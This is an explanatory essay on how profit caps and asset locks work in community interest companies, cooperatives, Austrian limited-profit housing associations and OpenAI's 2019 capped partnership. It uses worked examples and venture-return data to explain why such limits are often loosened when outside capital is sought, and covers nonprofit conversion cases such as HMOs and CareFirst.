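# Profit caps, asset locks and limited-return companies: why they are loosened when outside capital is needed

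## What a profit cap and an asset lock restrict

A profit cap is a legal or contractual limit on what investors may earn from a company. An asset lock stops a company from passing assets to private owners below market value and, if the company closes, requires its assets to go to a body under a similar rule. Both are found in organisations that trade like any other business but serve a stated purpose besides profit. They define the United Kingdom's community interest company (CIC), a type of limited company that Parliament created in 2004 for social enterprises. Cooperatives, which belong to their customers, workers or suppliers, commonly limit the return on their members' capital. Austrian law limits the profits of a large group of housing associations. From 2019 to 2025, contracts capped what investors could earn from their stakes in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT.

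These organisations sometimes need outside capital, meaning money from investors or lenders who are not their founders, members, users or donors. When they have sought it, they or their regulators have often loosened or dropped the limit. People disagree about the reasons, and the disagreement is about what exactly an investor gives up.

### The residual claim

After an ordinary company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes, whatever is left belongs to the shareholders. Economists call this right the residual claim. The claim has no upper limit, which is why people buy shares in companies that may well fail.

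Leftover profit can reach shareholders in several ways. The company can pay a dividend, buy back its shares, or close down and divide what it owns. A shareholder can also sell to someone else, at a price that reflects everything the buyer expects to receive later. Shareholders therefore still benefit from profit the company keeps, since each retained pound raises the total value of the shares by roughly a pound. A rule that blocks only one of these routes may restrict very little.

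The difference between a share's paid-up value and its market value matters for nearly every such rule. The paid-up value is what somebody actually paid the company for the share. A share the company issued for £1 has a paid-up value of £1 even if a buyer would now pay £8.

### Four ways to limit it

A dividend cap limits the yearly payment to shareholders to a percentage of either the money paid for the shares or the company's profit. *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* set both limits. The yearly dividend on each share, as a percentage of its paid-up value, could not exceed the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points. An aggregate cap also limited the total paid to all shareholders to 35% of distributable profits, which are the profits that company law allows a company to pay out.

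The two versions treat the investor quite differently. A cap on paid-up value makes a share resemble a loan, because the return depends on the sum put in and stops growing once the company can afford it. Under an aggregate cap the investor has a fixed slice of a profit that may grow without limit. The British regulator raised the per-share cap to a flat 20% in 2010 and abolished it in October 2014. The official notice, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), gave as reasons that the cap was complex, kept shareholders from sharing in a company's success and discouraged investors. The 35% aggregate cap remains. (Its base may not: according to Mondaq's *Goodbye To TECH 02/17BL*, the British government is consulting on replacing the distributable-profits test for all companies with a test of solvency.)

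Interest that rises with a company's profits needs its own cap, because a lender who receives it is close to being a shareholder. CICs may pay at most 20% a year on such debt. The limit does not apply to ordinary loans at commercial rates.

OpenAI used a total-return cap, which limits the total an investor can ever receive to a multiple of the sum invested. When OpenAI (2019) announced its new limited partnership, OpenAI LP, it set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. It negotiated the multiple with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the partnership.

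The asset lock restricts transfers of property instead of payments. According to the British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a CIC may transfer assets only if it receives full market value, if the recipient is another asset-locked body (such as a charity) named in its articles or approved by the Regulator, or if the transfer benefits the community. Shareholders cannot vote to remove the lock, and a CIC cannot become an ordinary company, only dissolve or become a charity.

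Two older rules have a similar effect. The non-distribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying any of its surplus to those who control it, which amounts to a dividend cap of zero. A cooperative's indivisible reserves are retained surpluses that its members may never divide among themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose investors pay £1m for all the shares of a new company. It earns £400,000 a year after tax for ten years and pays out as much as its rules allow. A buyer then pays £4m for the business, ten times its yearly profit, plus the full amount of any cash it has kept. Retained cash earns no interest, and an aggregate cap applies to each year's profit separately. The company produces £8m in total, £4m of profit and £4m from the sale. The total-return cap in the table is set at three times the investment for illustration.

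| Rule | Dividends over ten years | Received at the end | Total to investors | Left for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | £4.0m | £4.0m | £8.0m | nil |
| Dividend cap, 20% of paid-up value, no lock | £2.0m | £6.0m | £8.0m | nil |
| Aggregate cap, 35% of profit, no lock | £1.4m | £6.6m | £8.0m | nil |
| Total-return cap, 3 times | £3.0m | nil | £3.0m | £5.0m |
| Asset lock, no dividend cap | £4.0m | £1.0m | £5.0m | £3.0m |
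| Asset lock and 20% dividend cap | £2.0m | £1.0m | £3.0m | £5.0m |
| Asset lock and 35% aggregate cap | £1.4m | £1.0m | £2.4m | £5.6m |

Without an asset lock, neither dividend cap reduces the total that investors receive. The company retains £2m under one cap and £2.6m under the other, but the buyer pays the shareholders for that cash at the end. They would also receive it in a winding-up. The caps only delay the money. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the £8m is worth about £4.5m to the investors at the outset with no cap and about £4.1m with the 20% cap, and even that gap would close if the retained cash earned 8%. An asset lock is meant to stop shareholders from receiving the retained cash through a sale or winding-up.

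An asset lock without a dividend cap doesn't keep profit in the company, because the company can pay it out each year before there is anything to lock. In *Changes to the dividend and interest caps for community interest companies*, the CIC Regulator (2013) therefore described the caps as one of the main elements of the asset lock.

In the example's locked companies, the business still sells for the full £4m, but the money goes to the company. When the company closes, regulation 23 limits each shareholder to the paid-up value of their shares, here £1m in all, and the remainder goes to an asset-locked body. Regulations 24 and 25 apply the same limit to share buy-backs and reductions of capital, which would otherwise be easy ways to avoid it.

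Investors may still be able to profit by selling their shares to someone else, because these rules limit only what the company itself may pay out. An investor in the last company of the table might find a buyer willing to pay £1.4m, ten times the £140,000 of dividends permitted each year, while the company itself would return only £1m. Austrian housing law prevents such a gain by allowing shares in a limited-profit association to be transferred only at the nominal value of the initial investment.

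The total-return cap counts sale proceeds as well as dividends, so it limits what investors receive without a separate asset lock. The investors in the example reach their £3m cap midway through the eighth year and receive nothing after that. They also receive £3m under the lock with a 20% dividend cap, but only because the company is sold after ten years. If the sale came ten years later, they would receive another £2m in capped dividends, while the total-return cap would still limit them to £3m.

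The effect of a cap also depends on its level. At OpenAI's original 100 times, the cap in this example would be £100m, more than twelve times all that the company ever produced, so the investors would collect the full £8m. A dividend cap can also have no effect. With profits of £400,000, the 35% aggregate cap allows £140,000 a year and the 20% per-share cap allows £200,000, so only the aggregate cap restricts dividends. Once profits pass about £571,000, the per-share cap becomes the lower of the two. In a company that earned £1m a year, the aggregate cap would allow £350,000, but the per-share cap would limit shareholders to £200,000. The per-share cap, which Britain abolished in 2014, was therefore the one that restrained investors in the most profitable companies.

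### Why anyone accepts a limit

The best-known explanation for why founders accept these restrictions comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued in the Yale Law Journal in 1980 that nonprofits respond to a "contractual failure", in which some buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. A parent does not see how a nursery treats a child during the day, and a donor to famine relief never meets the people who are supposed to receive the food. In such cases, an owner who keeps the profit can gain by cutting corners, and the customer knows it. A ban on distributing profit removes much of that temptation, so customers and donors have more reason to trust the organisation with their money.

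Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a small model, in which even a wholly selfish founder may prefer the ban. The founder first chooses a legal form, then sells one unit of a good at a price P, and only afterwards decides on its quality q. No court can verify the quality. Customers foresee it correctly, however, and pay

P = z − m(Q − q),

where z is the price of a good of the benchmark quality Q, and m measures how much customers mind each step below it. Production costs c(q), which rises ever faster with quality. Falling short of the benchmark also costs the founder b(Q − q) in reputation or conscience.

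The founder of a for-profit firm keeps the profit in cash and raises quality until the last improvement costs as much as it saves in reputation: c′(q) = b. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter hours, and values each pound of these at a fraction d of a pound in cash. Skimping is now less rewarding, and the condition becomes d × c′(q) = b. Because d is below one, the nonprofit settles on a higher quality. Call the for-profit quality q₁ and the nonprofit quality q₂. The founder does better with the nonprofit if

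(b + m)(q₂ − q₁) − [c(q₂) − c(q₁)] > (1 − d)[z − m(Q − q₂) − c(q₂)].

The left side is the gain from being able to promise better quality and charge for it, and the right side is the loss from taking the surplus as perquisites instead of cash.

Invented numbers show how the founder's choice can change. Let c(q) be q²/2, with b = 1, d = 0.5, Q = 2, m = 6 and z = 10. The for-profit firm delivers quality 1 and can charge 4, which leaves its founder 2.5 after production and reputation costs. The nonprofit delivers quality 2 and charges 10. Its surplus of 8 is worth 4 to the founder, who therefore prefers the ban on distribution. If z rises to 20, the same good is far more lucrative, and the for-profit founder ends up with 12.5 and the nonprofit founder with 9. The founder now prefers to be free of the ban, even though customers need reassurance as much as before. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude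 that, in general, a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

They add that the commitment has value only if the founder cannot collect the revenue and then convert the firm to for-profit status, a condition that matters even more for the history of profit caps. Writing about American law around 2000, they judged the commitment fairly credible. Nonprofit hospitals did convert, but restrictions on the use of the profits removed most of the incentive, "although some abuses do occur".

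The model assumes a complete ban and no outside investors, so it applies only partly to capped companies. Where a cap weakens incentives depends on its design. Under a locked 35% aggregate cap, shareholders keep 35p of each extra pound of profit, however much the company makes. Under a total-return cap, they keep the whole pound until they reach the ceiling and nothing afterwards, so a very high multiple leaves the ordinary profit motive intact for years.

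Not everyone accepts the underlying theory. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the Michigan Law Review, confines contractual failure to donors and argues that nonprofits run for their customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, on the grounds that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The evidence on quality is inconclusive. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, but they concede that some studies of hospitals had trouble finding any difference. They suggest that quality a court cannot verify is also hard for an economist to measure, which may be right but also makes the theory difficult to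 refute.

A limited-profit housing company is a landlord whose owners accept a limit on dividends, usually in exchange for tax relief or public loans. In Austria, limited-profit housing associations are exempt from corporation tax in their main business and have preferential access to cheap public loans and public land, according to *The economic impacts of Limited-Profit Housing Associations in Austria* (Austrian Federation of Limited-Profit Housing Associations, 2021). In return, they charge rents that cover costs, observe a statutory limit on payments to their owners, and reinvest their surpluses in housing. The owners know what the subsidy is worth when they accept the limit, whereas a founder who accepts one in the hope of winning customers' trust has to guess how much that trust will bring in.

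### Four forms compared

The forms differ in what they restrict and, at least as much, in who has the power to alter the restriction.

| Form | What the limit applies to | Are the assets locked? | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community interest company (UK) | All dividends together, 35% of distributable profit; profit-linked interest, 20% a year | Yes, by statute | The caps: the Regulator, with a minister's approval. The lock: Parliament |
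| Cooperative | Usually the return on members' share capital | Only where statute or the society's own rules provide for it | The members, within limits set by law |
| Limited-profit housing company (Austria) | Profit within rents, payments to owners, resale price of shares | Yes, by statute | The legislature |
| OpenAI's partnership (2019) | Each investor's total return, 100 times for the first round | No statutory lock; the excess belonged to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board and the investors, by agreement |

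The entry for cooperatives leaves out a good deal of variety. In Britain, community benefit societies, which resemble cooperatives but trade for the public rather than their members, can choose to adopt a statutory asset lock. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) registers these societies, and its *Registration Function under the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 Guide* (2024) sets out its powers to act against one that breaches its lock. A society without the lock can amend its own rules on the use of assets if the FCA approves. Co-operatives UK, the movement's federation, describes the position of cooperatives proper as less clear.

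OpenAI's limit depended on agreements and on the nonprofit's control. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

Limits can be loosened or removed in several ways. A regulator may raise a cap, as Britain's did in 2010. Members may vote for demutualisation, which converts a member-owned organisation into a company owned by shareholders. Investors may also exchange their existing claims on a company for new ones, which is called a recapitalisation. In October 2025, OpenAI's investors exchanged capped interests for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose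 but does not limit investors' returns.

Organisations that need outside capital often loosen or abandon limits they once accepted. One explanation is that investors in risky ventures rely on a few very large gains to cover many losses, so they will not invest where a cap rules those gains out. Another is that value builds up under a limit and is released when the limit is removed, so the people with the power to remove it stand to profit from doing so. A third is that limits fail where law and financing suit them badly, but can last indefinitely where the law stops owners from removing them and the organisation borrows against a steady income.

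## The view that caps fall because risk capital needs large gains

An investor in a risky company with a cap bears the full loss if it fails, but gives up part of the rare large gains needed to offset such losses. People who hold this view conclude that such a company will struggle to attract outside capital and will eventually have to raise or abandon the cap.

Even investors with a social purpose have made this complaint. In Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies*, Mike Baker of Big Issue Invest, a British social investor, said "there wasn't a lot of upside" under the 10% limit on profit-linked interest, which the regulator had just decided to double after its 2013 consultation. Founders have reasoned the same way. In 2019 OpenAI called its cap of 100 times the investment "commensurate with the risks in front of us". In a post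 about its plan to issue ordinary shares instead, OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors "need conventional equity" at the scale of capital it then wanted.

### What a cap costs the investor

Let X be everything an investor would receive without a cap for each 1 invested, and let C be the cap. The capped investor receives

min(X, C),

which means X or C, whichever is smaller. If the company fails, X is zero and the cap gives the investor nothing in return. On average the cap costs

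E[X] − E[min(X, C)] = E[max(X − C, 0)],

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Only outcomes above C add to this cost.

Suppose a new company has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 5 times the investment, a 0.9% chance of returning 50 times and a 0.1% chance of returning 1,000 times. Each cell below shows how much one outcome adds to the expected return.

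| Return without a cap | Probability | No cap | Cap of 100 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.9% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Expected return** | | **1.90** | **1.00** | **0.65** |

The cap of 100 takes effect only one time in a thousand, yet it removes almost half of the expected return. The investor breaks even on average, and so earns nothing for taking the risk or waiting. Under the cap of 20, the investor loses an average of 35p per pound.

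A company that buys flats and lets them might have a 95% chance of returning 2.5 for each 1 invested over thirty years, in rent and the eventual repayment of the capital, and a 5% chance of returning only 1.5. The expected return is 2.45 with no cap, with a cap of 100 and with a cap of 20, because neither cap ever takes effect. How much a cap reduces the expected return depends on how much of that return comes from rare, large successes, so a cap that would make the new company a poor investment does not reduce the return to the landlord's investors.

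The formula also shows how safe a capped company must be for an investor to break even. If p is the chance that the investor gets anything back, the expected return cannot exceed p × C, so the investor loses money on average if p is below 1/C. A loan that pays 20% a year for ten years and is then repaid returns three times the amount lent, so the lender needs at least a one in three chance of full payment to break even. At the old British limit of 10%, the lender needed at least a one in two chance. This fits Baker's expectation that the higher limit would help CICs with a track record much more than early-stage ones.

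A fund that held a hundred companies like the one in the table would have about a nine in ten chance that none of them achieved the 1,000-fold success, in which case the cap of 100 would make no difference to it. But pension funds and endowments spread their money over many such funds, so they care about the average return.

### How concentrated the returns are

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined American startups that first received early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. They compared the total venture investment in each company with what investors received when it was sold, was listed on a stock market or went bankrupt. About 55% of the startups returned less than was invested. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment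 produced about half of the gross return. The database lacked final values for many companies, so the economists assumed them, but they report that a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

Investors' own records show a similar pattern. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses figures from Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments, representing 4.5% of the money, generated about 60% of the returns. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures. Almost two thirds of financings over the previous decade lost money, and fewer than 4% returned ten times or more. Writing for the data company PitchBook, Kyle Stanford (2025) put the figures at around 80% of investments returning no more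 than the sum invested and under 5% returning 20 times or more, in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*.

In Dixon's data, investments that returned more than ten times the money put in averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in the best ones. The best funds also lost money on more of their investments than the good funds did. A cap of 20 times the investment would therefore take much more from the best funds, which accept frequent losses in exchange for very large wins.

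These studies mostly count successes above five, ten or twenty times the investment, which leaves open how much of the return lies above 100. To estimate that, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. Researchers often use a power law, in which the chance of a return above x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −(α − 1). A smaller α means more frequent extreme successes. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) finds that α = 2.05, with a minimum return m of 0.35, fits the available data well. AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, estimated α at about 2.3 from its own deals. For such a distribution,

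E[min(X, C)] = m × (α − 1)/(α − 2) × [1 − (m/C)^(α − 2)/(α − 1)].

The 2023 paper puts the largest venture returns of the past two decades at 50 to 1,000 times the original investment. The table below therefore counts any return above 1,000 times as 1,000 times, and it uses the same minimum for both estimates.

| | α = 2.05 | α = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, no cap | 2.65 | 1.41 |
| With a cap of 100 | 2.07 (22% less) | 1.30 (8% less) |
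| With a cap of 20 | 1.63 (38% less) | 1.17 (17% less) |

The minimum of 0.35 is unrealistic, as the paper notes, because most failed investments return nothing. The levels in the table are therefore not very reliable, but the comparison is useful. A modest difference between estimates of α more than doubles the loss from a cap. Even under the heavier-tailed estimate, a cap of 100 removes much less than the 47% it removed in the example of the invented company. The argument is sound in principle, but how much it matters at any particular cap is quite uncertain.

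Some writers on finance think the profession overstates the importance of rare wins. CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of a professional body for investment analysts, gives the example of a hundred investments of $1m each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. Making the biggest win 10% more likely raises the total by only about 2%, whereas paying 10% less for every company improves all the outcomes. The proceeds add up to $217m (the article gives $260m). A cap of 100 times the investment would take nothing from this portfolio, and a cap of 20 times would take $30m, or 14%. The point about 10% improvements is correct, but a cap removes everything above the limit rather than making large wins slightly rarer.

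Investors could avoid the problem by accepting caps only on companies that would never become enormous, but they would have to know in advance which ones those are. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested and the companies' eventual returns. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) studied 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* They rebuilt each investor's portfolio 1,000 times with companies drawn at random from the same year, industry and region, and found that the real portfolios contained no more big successes than the random ones. They measured success by the size of a company's next funding round relative to the last, which is only a rough guide to what investors eventually earn.

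Researchers disagree about how much success in venture capital depends on skill. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) tracked individual American venture capitalists from 1996 to 2025 and found that past success predicts later success. The top 1%, about 120 people, made the investments behind some 57% of all net profits, and the top 5% about 90%. A cap can deter investors whether large wins come mostly from luck or from skill. If they are mostly luck, investors cannot tell which companies a cap will affect, so every capped share in a risky company is worth less to them. If they are mostly skill, a cap drives away the few investors a company would most like to have.

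The concentration also varies over time. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* shows that the ten largest unicorns, private startups valued at $1bn or more, held 51.8% of all unicorn value at the end of 2025, up from 18.5% in 2022. These are paper valuations, but if investors believe them, the same cap would have looked more expensive in 2025 than three years earlier.

### Selling the shares

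Venture funds make their profit by selling shares and seldom rely on dividends, because fast-growing young companies tend to reinvest their profits and a fund usually has to return its own investors' money within about ten years. Kerr and colleagues recount that the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5m in Google in 1999, and that by the time it sold in 2005 the stake was worth over $4bn, or 320 times the cost.

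If shares could be sold only at their paid-up value, Sequoia would have received $12.5m plus any dividends Google had paid. If a company pays no dividends in its first ten years, an investor who sells in that time can at best get the money back. Such a rule is much harsher than a total-return cap of 100, although it contains no explicit cap on profit. It matters little to an investor in rented flats, who is paid every year and can treat the shares much like a bond.

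The lack of an exit fully affects Austrian limited-profit housing associations but only partly affects CICs. It cannot explain why OpenAI gave up its cap, because OpenAI's early investors could still have made up to 100 times their money from a sale.

### Paying the staff

Young companies often pay their employees partly in shares because they are short of cash. A cap on those shares makes the company a less attractive employer than an uncapped rival, unless it pays higher wages to make up the difference, which requires more outside capital. In 2019 OpenAI gave employees capped stakes alongside the investors to "attract employees with startup-like equity". The technology news site TechCrunch noted at the time that OpenAI was competing for specialists with companies such as Google and Amazon.

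Suppose an employee receives shares with a starting value of $100,000 in the risky company described earlier. Their expected value is $190,000 without a cap, $100,000 with a cap of 100 and $65,000 with a cap of 20. To match the uncapped offer, the company would have to add $90,000 with a cap of 100 or $125,000 with a cap of 20.

That probably overstates what employees would demand. An investor can hold a hundred companies, but an employee usually works for one. In this example, the cap of 100 leaves the employee's payout unchanged 999 times out of 1,000, and most people would not give up much salary for the remaining chance of a larger payout. The cap of 20 affects one outcome in a hundred, including a plausible 50-fold success, so it is more likely to come up in a job negotiation.

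### Whether better terms can rescue the cap

A company could set the cap high enough to keep the expected return attractive. OpenAI did roughly this, and it worked for a time. It raised over $100m in its first capped round and then $1bn from Microsoft. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been enough.

The reply is that, at a given share price, every pound the investor keeps is a pound the social purpose loses. In the worked example, a cap of 100 leaves the investor with 1.00 and the purpose with 0.90. A cap of 1,000 takes nothing from the investor, so the purpose gets nothing. If investors would accept an expected return of 1.50, a cap of 600 would satisfy them and still leave 0.40 for the purpose. But such a compromise works only if the expected return without a cap is higher than investors require. Where investors have many other companies to choose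 from, and have already bid share prices up to the most they will pay, any cap low enough to reduce their expected return will lead some of them to invest elsewhere.

High caps are also a problem for the view itself, because investors who arrive late cannot expect such large multiples. A company worth $100bn would have to grow to $10 trillion before its newest shareholders made 100 times their money, so a cap at that level would cost them almost nothing. Yet late rounds are usually the largest, so the pressure to remove a cap should be greatest then. One partial explanation is that later investors may face lower caps, as OpenAI planned from the start. Another is that large investors prefer terms they already know how to value, and in 2024 OpenAI did say that it needed "less structural bespokeness". That preference may be real, but it is for familiar contracts, and a company could in principle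 satisfy it with a simpler cap.

Alternatively, the company can sell its shares more cheaply. If investors get k times as many shares for the same money, they receive min(kX, C) for each 1 invested. With a cap of 100, halving the price brings the expected return in the worked example back to exactly 1.90. With a cap of 20, the price has to fall by almost three quarters. With a cap of 15, no price is low enough, because the company returns something only one time in ten, so the investor's expected return cannot exceed 1.50.

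The existing owners have to give up those extra shares. A company that would have sold 20% of its shares to raise a given sum must sell 40% under the cap of 100 and about 76% under the cap of 20. On average the owners are no worse off, provided they receive the excess above the cap, but they give up most of the gains from an ordinary success in exchange for more of the gains from an extraordinary one. They may also lose control of the company. A company that expects to raise money only once might accept this, but one that needs a new round every year or two will soon run out of shares to sell.

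Some investors accept lower returns for a social purpose. Impact funds aim for social or environmental benefits as well as profit. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, estimated that investors in these funds knowingly accept annual returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower than those of ordinary venture funds. Investors willing to do so include development organisations, foundations and public pension funds.

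An investor who could earn 15% a year elsewhere and accepts 2.5 to 3.7 points less will have 20% to 28% less money after ten years. If α is 2.3, that sacrifice would cover the cost of a cap of 100 or even 20. If α is 2.05, it would roughly cover the cost of a cap of 100 but not one of 20, and in the worked example it would cover neither. Investors' goodwill could therefore be enough to sustain a cap on a moderately risky company, but the most speculative companies would need far more goodwill than Barber and colleagues found.

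Supporters of this view reply that this money is scarce, and that even fund managers who sympathise with a social purpose have to persuade their own backers. They can point to Indie.vc, an American venture programme for businesses that aimed at steady profits and could buy back the investors' stakes. According to Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021), its managers lost around 80% of their investors when they devoted a whole fund to the model, and raised $25m, compared with $85m for the previous fund. In ImpactAlpha's *Indie.vc prioritized 'revenues over rounds.' Investors balked*, the founder, Bryce Roberts, writes that institutional investors never shared his enthusiasm. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of a cap, because the backers also disliked a contract that fell somewhere between debt and equity, and the companies' slow fundraising made the fund's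 reported growth look poor.

### What the view predicts

If this explanation is right, caps should fall mainly at risky companies that need equity because they have no steady income to borrow against. They should fall shortly before a large fundraising round, and investors who had refused the capped terms should then invest. Landlords with reliable rents should be able to keep their caps. If a company or a regulator removes a cap and no new money follows, something else was probably keeping investors away.

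Before the British reform took effect, John Mulkerrin, co-founder of the CIC Association, told Pioneers Post that it would "open the floodgates" of social investment by ordinary savers. Stephen Lloyd, the lawyer widely credited with inventing the CIC, called that "a very optimistic view".

When a whole industry is attracting heavy investment, new money for a company that has dropped its profit cap is weaker evidence that the cap had kept investors away. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised* that American startups had raised $274.2bn in late-stage venture capital in 2026 by the end of May, 86.4% of it in four funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Of the three, only OpenAI had ever had a cap, which it had dropped a few months earlier.

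## The view that caps fall because their removal pays those who decide

A rival explanation is that the people who remove a profit cap, or press for its removal, want the value it has kept out of private hands. On this view, the need for capital gives them an opportunity to end the cap, and is sometimes only a pretext.

### Twenty years of retained profit

Suppose shareholders paid £10m for all the shares of a company that earns £3m a year. Its rules limit dividends to 5% of paid-up value, or £0.5m a year, and shareholders who leave get back only what they paid. The company retains the other £2.5m each year. After twenty years, ignoring interest, it holds £50m of reserves, but the shareholders can still redeem their shares for only £10m. If they vote to lift the restrictions, their shares entitle them to everything the company owns and are worth £60m.

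Their gain equals a hundred years of capped dividends. If they had voted after five years, they would have gained £12.5m, so the temptation grows with every profitable year. The £60m figure is cautious because it values the business itself at the £10m that shareholders put in. A buyer who paid ten times the yearly profit would pay £30m for the business and £50m for the cash.

Managers can make the same sixfold gain without waiting twenty years if they buy shares at paid-up value just before the vote. If they bought a fifth of the shares, they would pay £2m for a stake worth £12m.

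The losers are harder to identify. The £50m might have saved 100,000 future customers £500 each, but many of them do not yet know that they will be customers, and none has a vote. A shareholder with 1% of the shares stands to gain £500,000, which is a strong reason to campaign. Taxpayers and a charity's beneficiaries are in a similarly weak position to the customers and depend on an official to represent them. In 1996 the co-director of the West Coast office of Consumers Union, an American consumer group, complained in The American Prospect that such officials usually lacked the staff and experience for the job. Maryland's insurance commissioner had not planned public hearings on the conversion of the state's Blue Cross health insurer until a newspaper drew attention to it.

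### Critics of conversions

The argument is most developed in American writing on nonprofits that become for-profit companies. Goddeeris and Weisbrod point out in *Why Not For-Profit?* that donations, tax subsidies and volunteers typically helped nonprofits build their wealth, and that nonprofits accepted the non-distribution constraint in return. An insider who later acquires that wealth cheaply benefits from this support without keeping to the constraint. The law professor Darryll Jones says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that trustees who buy a nonprofit's assets for themselves want the lowest price, although their duty as sellers is to get the highest.

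Critics of demutualisation make a similar case about members. According to Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, a 1986 law gave members of British building societies a way to reach reserves that had been almost untouchable, and managers and short-term investors could organise for conversion more easily than borrowers could resist it. Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring have also complained of undisclosed conflicts of interest and a doubtful valuation, as Bracy (2026) does in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

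Much of the early evidence comes from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American insurers that provide care through a network of doctors. Many began as nonprofits because only nonprofits could get federal grants. The American Prospect article looks at four HMOs that became for-profit and compares the values regulators accepted at conversion with their later market values.

| HMO | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
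|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45m, within a year | 125 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20m (1986) | 200 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4m (1985) | $40m (1986) | 10 times |
| Family Health Plan | $38m | $135m, two years later | 3.6 times |

A campaigner chose these examples, and growth made possible by new capital may explain some of the increase. But it can hardly explain a 125-fold rise within a year. Some regulators had counted only tangible property, leaving out the company's name, contracts with doctors and subscriber list, which were often its most valuable assets.

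### Greed, misjudgement and deadlines

In its crudest form, this view holds that insiders remove the cap to enrich themselves. When the Californian HMO HealthNet converted in 1992, 33 executives bought 20% of it for $1.5m. By April 1996 their shares were worth about $315m. Insiders can also profit without buying shares. Consumer Reports (2013) lists stock options, higher salaries at the new company and "golden parachute" payments for those who leave. HealthNet's successor paid its chief executive $8.8m in 1994, while the chairman of Kaiser Permanente, a much bigger organisation that remained a nonprofit, had a salary of $803,000.

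Directors with a conflict of interest may still be sincere. They must judge how much capital the organisation will need in ten years, and since honest forecasts differ widely, they can easily come to believe the one that justifies a profitable deal. Their advisers may also stand to gain from that conclusion.

CareFirst, a nonprofit health insurer based in Maryland, shows how hard it is to separate greed from misjudgement. In 2001 its board chose to convert it to a for-profit company and sell it to WellPoint, a for-profit insurer, for $1.3bn, later raised to $1.37bn. Consultants had advised the board to grow by merging, and its investment bankers had said CareFirst was not viable as a nonprofit. The state regulator, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), took more than 100 hours of testimony and rejected the deal. Its outside experts had concluded that CareFirst could meet its capital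 needs other than acquisitions without converting. *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (Community Catalyst, 2003) recounts that the regulator also found CareFirst had never shown why raising more capital for mergers would be in the public interest.

The regulator reported that the auction "seemed designed to end in a tie". In a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003), the commissioner explained that two bids at the same price left room to negotiate over bonuses and management's role in the merged company. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Big Fish Gets Away But WellPoint Is Still Set on Growing* puts the planned severance payments at $117m, about 8.5% of the price. The regulator found that the original pay package "clearly and blatantly" broke a state law against insiders profiting from a conversion.

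The consultants had proposed the strategy by 1999, well before the bidders began to discuss pay, so the pay talks are weaker evidence of self-enrichment than they appear. The regulator also criticised the board for failing to appreciate its own bank's conflict of interest. Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that opposed such conversions, reports that the regulator's staff found no sign in more than 10,000 pages of board papers and other records that the directors had considered their duty to the nonprofit mission. That neglect could lead directors to give the organisation away too cheaply even if they weren't corrupt.

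Investors can also force the decision. Suppose they provide £30m on condition that the company removes its cap within two years or pays them back. Once the company has spent the money, its directors may reasonably prefer removing the cap to insolvency, even if they gain nothing themselves. By then the company does need the capital, but only because of an earlier contract. Investors in two of OpenAI's funding rounds reportedly had a right of this kind.

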